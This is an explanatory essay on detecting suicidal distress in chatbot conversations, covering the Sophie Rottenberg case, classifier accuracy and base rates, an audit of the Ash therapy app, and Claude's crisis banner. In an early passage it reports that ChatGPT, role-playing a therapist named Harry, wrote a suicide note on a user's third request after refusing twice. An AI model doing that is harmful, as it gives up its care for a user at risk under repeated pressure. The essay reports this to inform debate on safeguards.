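# Detecting user distress in AI conversations without building a monitoring apparatus

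## What counts as distress, and what makes detection surveillance

Distress detection is the use of software to notice when a person talking to a chatbot is suffering, especially when that person is thinking about suicide. Companies do not sell ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants as health care, but people talk to them about grief, panic and thoughts of death. Some operators, the companies that run chatbots, rely on the chatbot to answer kindly and give a helpline number. Others scan conversations with separate software, have staff read the worrying ones, or alert a relative or the police. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods" and to refer users who express it to crisis services (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, *Beyond the Flag*, 2026). How far operators should go is a hard question because software that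 can find a user in danger can also be used to monitor every user.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend found on her laptop that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, using a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist named Harry. The log runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Much of it is about ordinary things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). But she also told Harry that she was having suicidal thoughts. The chatbot called her brave for saying so and gave her a six-step list that included therapy, a safety plan and 988, the US suicide and crisis line. It refused twice to write her a suicide note, but wrote one the third time she asked.

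Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, published some of the messages in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Around early November, Rottenberg wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. She also wrote that she was not being truthful with her therapist and had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts. In December she told her parents that she was suicidal, but described it as a passing crisis and said they did not have to worry. NPR's headline therefore overstates things a little, because her family knew by the end that she was suicidal, though not how bad it was.

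*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. She does think more of her daughter's pain would have reached real people without it. In her essay, she asks whether someone should have programmed Harry to report the danger to a person who could step in. But according to WKBW, in *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine*, her daughter, Rottenberg, had told the chatbot in a prompt to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

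### Distress, ideation and acute risk

Distress, the broadest term here, covers any emotional suffering that someone expresses or implies in a conversation, from a low mood to a crisis. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or an intention to act. Clinicians often grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose definitions the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) prints in *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*. The scale starts with a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up. It then moves to general thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts of a method, some intent to act, and finally a specific plan with intent. It lists behavior separately, including preparations such as writing a note.

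The messages in this table are invented.

| Term | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Suffering, with no mention of death | "I've cried every night this week and I can't let anyone at work see it." |
| Suicidal ideation | Thoughts of dying or of ending one's life | "Some nights I hope I just won't wake up." |
| Plan | Details of how, where or when | "I've worked out how I'd do it, but I know I never would." |
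| Intent | A decision, or part of one, to act | "I haven't thought about how. I just know I'm going to end my life." |
| Acute risk | Signs of serious harm within hours or days | "I've written the letters. It's tonight." |

Real messages are harder to classify. In a single sentence of her November message, Rottenberg gave a plan with a date and expressed reluctance to carry it out. Even the helpline staff in *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* had no firm consensus on what made a risk "imminent", though most looked for a plan within a set time.

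Other messages contain the words of suicide without the risk, or concern a risk to someone other than the writer. A novelist writes, "Draft the scene where Mara leaves her brother a goodbye note." Someone's friend writes, "My roommate says she doesn't want to be here anymore. What do I say to her?" An office worker writes, "If this file crashes again I'm going to kill myself." Krishnan and colleagues point out that some researchers grade how harmful a text is and others grade the danger to its author, and both call the result detection of suicide content. The scene about Mara could rank high on the first measure and at the bottom of the second, unless the novelist is writing about themselves, which the text alone may not settle. In the second message, the person in danger is probably the roommate rather than the friend, and a good answer helps the friend to help her. *An Examination of Generative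 AI Response to Suicide Inquires* followed popular chatbots' answers to such questions for a year and found that they expressed empathy for both the friend who asked and the person at risk.

Each level in the four-level scheme of Krishnan and colleagues calls for a different response. For third-party concern and general mentions of suicide, making resources available is enough. Passive ideation calls for conversation, a safety plan made with the person, and follow-up. Once a person is considering a method or has access to one, clinicians promptly evaluate them and put the means out of reach. A recent or imminent attempt is a psychiatric emergency. An operator that responds to all four levels in the same way will either send emergency help when a conversation would be enough or offer only a phone number in an emergency.

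### Detecting what someone said, predicting what they will do

A reader can tell from a person's words whether they have expressed a wish to die, but medicine is bad at predicting whether they will attempt suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. Of the people who had expressed them, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was 0.3%. Plans were a stronger sign than thoughts alone, though only four of the studies examined plans, and results varied widely between studies.

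Trained clinicians who interview the patient also struggle to predict suicide. Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, examined 269,374 evaluations of US veterans, of which 144 were followed by suicide within 30 days. The researchers chose that window to study acute risk, but it is much longer than the hours or days that matter in a live conversation. Clinicians had rated the acute risk as low in 73 of those 144 evaluations and as high in only 24. Patients rated high were about three times as likely to die by suicide in that month as patients rated low. Still, only about one high rating in 800 was followed by a suicide within the month, though some of the others may have led to care that prevented one. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide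 and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for choosing whom to treat.

All of this evidence comes from clinics, registries and health records. A chatbot may hold far more of a person's own words than a clinic does, but none of these studies tests whether that helps. For now, it is safest to treat a detector's output as a description of what someone wrote. A person who writes that they want to die is suffering whether or not they would ever act, so the output is reason enough to offer help at once, but a much weaker reason to override what they want.

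### The two kinds of error

The usual detector is a classifier, a model that reads text and scores how likely it is to belong to a category such as suicidal ideation. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores above it. Older tools match words instead, so they need extra rules to account for context. A query from the US public health agency (CDC, 2026) that finds suicidal ideation in health records has to exclude "end of battery life" and the many ways a clinician can write that a patient denies suicidal thoughts. It also has to catch misspellings of "suicide" without catching "resuscitate".

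A false positive is a flag on someone who is not in the category, such as the office worker with the crashing file. A false negative is a missed case. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Suppose a classifier scores the novelist's scene at 0.7 and a tired, indirect message from someone who means to die at 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 flags the novelist and misses the person in danger. A threshold of 0.4 catches that person, but it still flags the novelist, along with everyone else who scored between 0.4 and 0.6. No threshold gets both right, so doing that requires a better classifier or more of the conversation.

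*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) shows how low a threshold can go. It includes a prompt for a deliberately "ultra-sensitive" detector, whose warning signs include chronic stress, panic attacks, poor sleep and exhaustion, and which counts anything ambiguous as suicidal. Such a detector would miss few people at risk, but it would also flag many people under ordinary stress, such as university students during exams.

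Suicidal thinking also has a low base rate, meaning that very few of the conversations a detector reads involve it. Even an accurate classifier can therefore raise more false flags than true ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The share of flags that are true cases, called the positive predictive value, can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are both high.

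Misjudging the severity of distress matters too. Krishnan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which many developers use to screen text, on 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, each graded at one of four levels of severity. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching true cases and penalizes false flags, the tool scored 0.86 at separating the two more severe levels from the two milder ones, but only 0.40 at telling all four apart. It tended to err towards the most severe level. One psychiatrist supplied nearly all the grades, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Overrating severity matters most where the top level triggers the strongest response.

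The harm an error does depends on how the operator responds to the flag. If the operator flags a novelist's draft by mistake, showing a helpline number is a small annoyance, but sending the police is much more serious. Even a mild response can hurt. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) warns, in its instructions for grading conversations with the therapy chatbot Ash, that a wrong flag is "jarring and distressing", and also that people at real risk may deny it. A low threshold for flagging is reasonable for an operator whose only response is gentle, but not for one that calls the police.

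### Why look, and why not

The case for detection is that people tell chatbots things they tell no one else. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, a 22-year-old woman said she turned to it when she felt suicidal and could not talk to anyone in her life without worrying them. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 64% of the chatbot users then in psychological treatment had not told their therapist about those conversations, whatever the subject. People also hid suicidal thoughts from others before chatbots existed. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported such thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than a day later. A chatbot's operator may therefore have the only warning that someone is suicidal.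 By OpenAI's own figures, more than a million ChatGPT users a week write about suicidal plans or intent. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that she would like a trained person to be able to join such a conversation.

The case against starts from the same evidence. People may speak freely to a chatbot because no one is watching. One adolescent in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* found it almost easier to open up "because you know it's not human". Research on therapy suggests that some people hold back from human listeners because they fear what disclosure will lead to. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) asked 66 clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller,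 as *When the clinician becomes the manager* reports. Among the young people in *Non-disclosing youth*, the most common reason for silence was doubt that the professional would keep it confidential. Uncertainty alone can also keep people silent. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counselor because they did not know that state's reporting laws.

None of these studies measured whether people stop confiding in a chatbot once they learn that it can raise an alarm, so applying the findings about therapists to chatbots is a reasonable guess. The therapy clients' answers suggest that people are less afraid of someone noticing their distress than of what might happen next. Reiley suspects that her daughter may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist for fear of being committed, whereas talking to a robot "had fewer consequences". If Harry had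 been known to report, someone might have learned of Rottenberg's plan in November and she might have lived, but she might also have told Harry nothing.

### Five questions for every case

The privacy question about chatbots is what happens beyond the reply, not whether the model reads the message. Most chatbots run on the operator's computers, and the model has to process every message to reply. When it recognizes despair and answers with a helpline number, it has detected distress without anyone else learning of it. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described classifiers that automatically blocked unsafe answers and a small team that read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could refer imminent threats to the police, but the company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

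Five questions bring out the differences between such arrangements:

1. Where does software read the text? It may do so on the operator's servers or on the user's own phone or computer, which is on-device processing and means that the text need not go anywhere else for the check.
2. Who sees it? Perhaps only software. In human review, a person who works for the operator reads the flagged conversation. Escalation is the wider term for passing a flag to anyone other than the user, whether a reviewer, a relative or a police force.
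3. What does the operator keep? A chat history that the user can reread is one kind of record. A note that this user seemed suicidal in March is another, and more sensitive. An aggregate statistic, a count over many users, names none of them.
4. What follows from a flag? It could be a gentler reply, a phone number on the screen, a message to a friend or a knock at the door.
5. Who chose this? An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on. Otherwise the operator has decided for the user, or a parent, a school or a legislature has.

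A monitoring apparatus is a standing system that reads identifiable conversations, keeps records of who is at risk, and can act on people without their choice. All three are required. Software that shows a helpline number and then deletes the message reads identifiable text, but it doesn't meet the definition because it keeps no list and contacts nobody except the user. Neither does a system that alerts a friend the user named in advance, because it acts on the user's instructions. But an operator can build a monitoring apparatus one part at a time. If it stores its flags, even if only to improve its classifier, it already has a list of people at risk.

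Rottenberg's conversations with Harry fell well short of that definition. OpenAI's servers processed them and the log survived, but neither NPR nor Reiley describes anyone at the company reading the log, recording that Rottenberg was in danger, or contacting anyone while she was alive.

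## How accurate detection is on real conversations: the Ash study

Most studies of distress detection test software on invented messages, public forum posts or medical records. *Beyond Simulations* instead tested a detector on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a therapy chatbot made by the New York company Slingshot AI. Four of the study's six authors work at Slingshot, which also helped fund a fifth author's research. The users had agreed to share their conversations for research, so they may differ from other Ash users in how distressed or trusting they are.

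Two parts of Ash can respond to a user in danger. The conversational model, which writes the replies, should recognize suicidal thoughts and self-harm and give the number of a crisis line. A separate safety classifier reads the user's messages but not the replies. It first flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If that check confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The banner does not depend on what the conversational model writes, so it can appear during a calm conversation about, for example, a suicide attempt years ago.

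### How the researchers looked for misses

A missed case is hard to find because nothing has flagged it, and 20,000 conversations are too many for clinicians to read. So the researchers used an LLM judge, a large language model with written instructions for labeling transcripts. They ran it four times on each conversation to label whether the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. In September 2025, one flag in four runs was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. That produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

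| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of those, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of those, given no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier had missed all 80 confirmed sessions, but in 77 of them the conversational model had still given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm rather than suicide. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session. Another promised Ash to contact a real person but got no phone number. In the third session, Ash talked the user through an urge to cut without mentioning a crisis line, and the user wrote that the urge had gone away.

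Some of the distress the classifier missed was hard to detect from a single message. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colors, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag it, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. The conversational model caught nearly everything the classifier missed, which is encouraging for anyone worried about surveillance.

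### What 80 misses say about the classifier

The study reports a failure rate of 0.38%, which is the three sessions without crisis resources divided by the 800 that the judge flagged. That denominator is too large, because the methods section defines the failure rate as a share of confirmed cases. Psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of the 800, and they did not read the 456 that the classifier had also caught. Dividing by the 80 confirmed cases gives 3.75%, but that is how often the conversational model failed in cases the classifier had missed, so the rate for everyone at risk would be lower. Dividing by all 20,000 sessions gives 0.015%, but nearly all of those sessions contained nothing to detect.

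The classifier's sensitivity is harder to work out because no clinician checked the 456 sessions that both it and the judge flagged. If all of them were true cases, the classifier caught 456 out of 536, or 85%. If some were false alarms, its sensitivity was lower.

Clinicians also read 600 sessions chosen at random, without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. At that rate, the full 20,000 sessions would contain about 200 true cases rather than 536. With 80 missed, the classifier would have caught about 120 of the 200, a sensitivity of 60%. This is only a rough guess, because with six cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. But even 2.2% would mean about 430 true cases and a sensitivity of about 81%, so 85% is probably too high. If the judge overlooked some cases, the classifier may also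 have missed more than 80.

The conversational model gave crisis resources in all six of the randomly sampled cases. From zero failures in 600 sessions, the researchers calculate that failures are unlikely to exceed 0.5% of all conversations. (When an event never occurs in *n* trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*.) This limit offers little reassurance, because only about 1% of conversations called for crisis resources, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean failing about half the people at risk. The three failures found in the larger audit are better evidence that failures are rare.

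In the random sample, the judge flagged 11 sessions, and five of those flags were false. Its specificity was still 99.2%, because it correctly left 589 of the 594 harmless sessions unflagged. The study does not report how many of the classifier's flags were wrong.

Clinicians had to read more than 900 sessions to learn this, and most of those sessions contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An operator that wants to know what its detector misses needs someone to read conversations the detector did not flag. It can limit the intrusion, as this study did, by asking users for permission, removing identifying details and reading only a sample.

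### Why most flags can be false

Published accuracy figures are often higher than Ash's, but many come from easier tests. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter from Verily, a health technology company that employs eight of the nine authors. Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages. Half described crises, including suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis, and 91% of those stated the danger directly. The other half were about routine health matters such as appointments and insurance. The filter decides whether a message describes a crisis and then what kind. It correctly labeled 119 of the 126 messages about suicide, a sensitivity of 94.4%, and wrongly applied the suicide label to 17 of the other 1,674, a specificity of 99.0%.

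In this test, 87.5% of the suicide flags were true. But 7% of the messages were about suicide, a far higher share than most chatbots would receive. The positive predictive value depends on that share, the base rate:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of people the filter flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. Suppose 1% of a million people are suicidal. The filter finds 9,440 of those 10,000 people, but it also flags 1% of the other 990,000, which is 9,900 people, so only 49% of its flags are correct. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users write about suicidal plans or intent. At that base rate, the filter finds 1,416 people, misses 84 and raises 9,985 false alarms, so about 12% of its flags are correct.

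The table repeats the calculation with other figures from the same paper. The last three columns assume a base rate of 0.15%.

| How the filter was tested | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags at a 1% base rate | True flags at 0.15% | Found per million | Missed per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, all 1,800 messages | 94.4% | 99.0% | 49% | 12% | 1,416 | 84 | 9,985 |
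| Suicide, only the 898 messages already flagged as a crisis | 96.7% | 97.8% | 31% | 6% | 1,450 | 50 | 22,000 |
| Any crisis, 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 7% | 1% | 1,473 | 27 | 141,000 |

The figures in the middle row do not apply to a million ordinary users, because they measure how well the filter tells suicide from other crises after it has discarded most harmless messages. The bottom row is more worrying. When Nelson and colleagues tried the filter on a dataset from another company, NVIDIA, it still caught nearly every crisis but wrongly flagged one in seven harmless messages.

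All these numbers hold only if the filter makes errors at the same rate on real users as it did in the test. That is doubtful, because people write jokes, song lyrics and crime novels as well as ordinary questions. The numbers also hold only if the filter reads one message from each person. At a specificity of 99%, someone who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A system that scans every message can therefore falsely flag a large share of its users over time.

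An operator can raise the share of true flags by accepting more misses. On Verily's messages, OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 42% of crises, partly because its categories do not cover some of them, but it flagged just one of the 900 harmless messages. Nelson and colleagues calculate that, at a base rate of 1%, 81% of its flags would be true, compared with 56% for their own filter. On the NVIDIA dataset, that advantage nearly disappeared, and fewer than one in ten flags from either product would be true.

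Adding a second stage of checking helps much more. If a second checker kept 90% of the true cases and discarded 95% of the false alarms, it would reduce the filter's 1,416 true flags to 1,274 and its 9,985 false ones to 499, so 72% of the remaining flags would be true. However, the number of missed people would rise from 84 to 226, because the second checker would discard some true cases and couldn't recover those the filter had missed. The gain would also be smaller if both stages tended to make the same mistakes, as two language models might with a dark joke.

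The second checker can be software, as it is in Ash's classifier, and then nobody else needs to see the messages. Nelson and colleagues recommend human oversight instead, because they expect the filter to raise too many false alarms to act alone. In the example above, human reviewers would read messages from about 11,400 people per million to find 1,416 at risk. That may be worth doing before an operator calls somebody's family, but it is hard to justify if the only result is a helpline number on the screen, which the software could show to all 11,400.

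### When clinicians disagree about the answer

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector matches the correct labels, but clinicians don't always agree on what those are. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected 2,252 messages from public mental health datasets. Four experts sorted 206 of them into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal ideation, self-harm and anxiety, or marked them as no crisis. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts chose the same label about two-thirds of the time.

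The experts disagreed mostly about how severe distress had to be to count as a crisis. When one expert labeled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. They disagreed much less about suicidal ideation, so a detector for suicidal thoughts has a fairly clear target, unlike a detector for distress in general. If a general distress detector flags a frightened message that one clinician would have left alone, another clinician might well have flagged it.

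Other studies report better agreement, partly because their clinicians had an easier task. The two clinicians who labeled Verily's invented messages only had to choose between crisis and no crisis, and their kappa was 0.99. Ash's psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 sessions. But when two clinicians rechecked the NVIDIA messages, they changed 7% of the existing labels, with nearly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Such labeling errors can make a detector look less accurate than it is, or more accurate if it has learned the same errors.

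Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that a language model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. They used it to label the remaining messages and to grade the replies of five models, including GPT-4o mini itself. The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.35% for GPT-5 nano to 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast for suicidal ideation, and from 1.2% to 17.5% for self-harm. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o mini was a less consistent grader than the human experts, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between models. Ash's conversational model made up for nearly all of its classifier's misses, but an operator should test its own model before assuming it would do the same.

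### Whose distress goes unnoticed

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's suicidal users write in standard English and the classifier catches 90% of them. If it catches only 40% of the other 10%, who write in another language or dialect, its overall sensitivity is still 85%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would not notice that most people in the smaller group were getting no response.

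There is little evidence on whether real detectors do this. The Ash audit does not break down its results by language, dialect or age. Verily's messages were all in English. About 9% of its crisis messages contained slang or coded words, such as "unalive", but those words change quickly, especially among teenagers. An operator could find out by testing its detector on separate samples from different groups. If it had to start recording users' age or background to do this, users would lose some privacy, so volunteers would be a better source.

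Error rates vary by the kind of distress. In Verily's test, OpenAI's tool caught 92% of messages about violence towards others and 68% of those about suicide, but only 27% of those about eating disorders, which its categories only partly cover. Error rates also vary by setting. A review by McHugh and colleagues found that expressed suicidal thoughts identified 46% of later suicides among psychiatric patients but only 22% in other settings. Many chatbot users have probably never seen a psychiatrist, so results from patients may overstate how well detection would work for them.

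### Predicting a death

Predicting suicide is much harder than recognizing what someone has written. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance. One objection is that the review looked at risk factors, such as depression or an earlier attempt, one at a time, while a clinician weighs many together.

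Computer models can combine many factors too, but because suicide is rare, most of their flags are false alarms. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies of more than 14 million people. Most models separated high-risk from low-risk people fairly well, but in most, no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. McHugh and colleagues found a similar problem with using suicidal thoughts alone to predict suicide. The specificity was 86%, so about one in seven people who did not die by suicide had still expressed such thoughts.

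Newer algorithms have not solved the problem. In the 2025 review by Spittal and colleagues, machine learning models had a sensitivity of 45% to 82% and a specificity of 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. Between 6% and 17% of their flags were correct, which is no better than the rate for older questionnaires. Most of those studies followed patients. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, the reviewers estimate that only about one in 1,000 flags from an algorithm of similar quality would be correct.

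In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) argue that better software can't fix this, because the main obstacle is that suicide is rare. They cite a calculation that if a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity screened everyone in the United States, only 1.3% of its flags would be correct. They also describe a review in which about 70% of the patients who injured themselves after leaving the hospital had been rated not at risk by clinicians.

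Shorter time windows make prediction worse, because fewer people die by suicide in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modeled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, a group with an unusually high suicide rate. A typical risk assessment would produce about 77 false alarms for each death it correctly predicted over a year, about 660 over a week, and about 4,600 over a day. The one-day figure is a rough estimate, but the pattern matters for chatbots, whose operators may have to decide within minutes whether someone is in danger that night.

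The model assumes that a warning is no more informative than an ordinary risk assessment. A message saying "I've written the letters. It's tonight" is surely stronger evidence, although none of these reviews measures how much stronger. In the few studies of suicide plans that McHugh and colleagues found, having a plan was associated with about 8.5 times the odds of a later suicide, compared with about three times for suicidal thoughts in general.

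One approach Teismann and colleagues describe is to respond to how severe a person's suicidal thoughts are now, on the grounds that doing nothing about a plausible threat to someone's life is unacceptable. They do not conclude that clinicians should stop asking about suicide or wait for certainty before acting. Their approach gives an operator good reason to respond to the message about the letters without claiming to know what will happen.

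## Showing help only to the user: Claude's crisis banner

Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, has a safeguard much like Ash's. When software detects talk of suicide or self-harm, a banner offering help appears on the user's screen. Anthropic's account of the system doesn't mention sending the flag to a reviewer, a relative or the police. But Ash is a therapy app, whereas Claude's users may be debugging code or writing a crime novel, so Claude's banner has many more chances to appear to someone who doesn't need it.

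### From a message to a banner

The detector is a classifier that Anthropic describes as a small AI model, separate from Claude. It scans claude.ai conversations as they happen, looking for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's published protocol also covers people asking how to help someone else. The novelist drafting Mara's goodbye note and the friend worried about a roommate are therefore meant to see the banner, so flagging them is not an error by Anthropic's definition.

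The banner offers local helplines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain, chosen by the user's location from a directory that ThroughLine maintains. It also offers a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes and doesn't require an account. In it, the user writes down their own warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer.

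Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that they can dismiss the banner and that it will then stay hidden for about two hours. Anthropic sends neither the conversation nor any account details to the helplines or to Koko. A helpline learns about a user only if that user gets in touch, and they don't have to give a name. Under the helpline's own rules, staff generally keep conversations confidential but may contact someone else if they believe a person is in immediate, serious danger.

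Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of Claude's website and app between January and late February 2026, in which testers posed as teenagers. When they signaled a crisis, a panel let them call or text 988 without leaving the app. When one tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help, Claude kept returning to the subject.

### What a false alarm costs

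Anthropic says it would rather offer support to people who don't need it than miss someone who does. If suicidal users are as rare as OpenAI estimates, a filter like Verily's would raise about seven false alarms for every person it found. Showing seven unnecessary banners is acceptable if an eighth reaches someone who needs it. Anthropic's classifier may be better or worse than Verily's, but a low threshold makes sense over a wide range of accuracy because an unnecessary banner does so little harm.

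A novelist who spends a working day on a book about suicide could still see the banner four or five times, even with the two-hour pause between appearances. The pause could also keep the banner from someone who needs it. A user whose low mood brings it up at nine in the evening may be in acute danger by ten, and Anthropic mentions no exception for a conversation that gets worse, so the user would depend on Claude's reply until the pause ends.

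A banner can also feel dismissive to someone who has just shared the worst thing on their mind and gets a phone number for somebody else in reply. Koko once asked flagged users of its app why they were unlikely to use the helplines it had shown them, and the most common answer was "I just want to chat". Common Sense Media has the opposite concern. It says Claude ends most of its replies with another question, when it should quickly direct people in a mental health crisis to real-world care. Each complaint seems right about different people. A banner beside the conversation suits both groups better than a chatbot that stops talking and recites a number, because the user can ignore the banner and carry on.

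The last drawback is that the banner reveals the scanning. A user who had thought of the chat as private finds out, at a bad moment, that software has been checking it for signs of suicide risk. Some may say less afterwards. Hiding the scanning would be worse. The banner at least shows people that they have been flagged and lets them judge for themselves whether the software was right, which they couldn't do if their conversation went silently to a reviewer.

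The user can't easily opt out, either. Anthropic describes how to dismiss a banner but mentions no setting that turns detection off. Sophie Rottenberg had told ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals. An instruction like that can change what a chatbot writes, but it should have no effect on a separate classifier, which doesn't take instructions from the conversation. This makes it harder for a user to prevent the banner from appearing, but it also means the operator overrules the user's request. That seems defensible for a message the user can close with one tap.

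### What happens to the flag

Anthropic promises "no consequences for your account based on your decision to access resources". This covers a user's decision to call a helpline or write a safety plan, but not the flag that triggered the banner.

Anthropic does not say on that help page or in its protocol whether it stores the flags, for how long, or whether its staff can look up who has received one. Some record of the last banner must exist for two hours for the pause to work, but it could be kept in the user's own browser. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems. Stored flags would help with that, though a company can also test a classifier on invented messages or on conversations that users have volunteered.

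This missing detail matters because the banner is far from a monitoring apparatus if Anthropic deletes the flags, but if Anthropic keeps them attached to accounts, only its own policy stops it from acting on them.

Anthropic does intervene with some users in other ways. Under the protocol, when a user or a third party reports a concern about somebody's safety, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is and decides on a response, but it does not say what the possible responses are. Separate classifiers look for users who say they are under 18, whom Claude's terms do not allow. Anthropic says that those flags go to review and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A girl who writes that she is 16 and wants to die could get a helpline number because of one classifier and lose her account because of another. This combination may be rare in practice, since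 Common Sense Media found that Claude kept talking to testers even when it had substantial evidence that they were teenagers.

### Leaving recognition to the reply

An operator could do without the classifier and rely on the chatbot to notice distress as it writes its answer. This has a privacy advantage because it doesn't produce a label for the conversation. The classifier reads only what the chatbot already processes, but an operator can store, count and search its labels far more easily than transcripts.

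Anthropic has published several rounds of tests of how well Claude replies. In the single-turn test, Claude answers one message that carries a clear risk, such as someone in crisis asking for methods of self-harm. In the multi-turn test, it responds throughout a simulated conversation. The testers check, among other things, whether it asks clarifying questions and whether it offers resources "without being overbearing". The table gives the share of appropriate responses. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation on claude.ai begins.

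| Model | Test round | Single-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 97.2% | 56% | not given |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 98.7% | 78% | not given |
| Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 98.6% | 86% | not given |
| Fable 5 | September 2026 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
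| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The 2026 rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests. Anthropic had revised the tests since 2025, so the lower multi-turn figures do not prove that Claude got worse. But Anthropic did acknowledge regressions in how Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm when it released that model, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed them. Later that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

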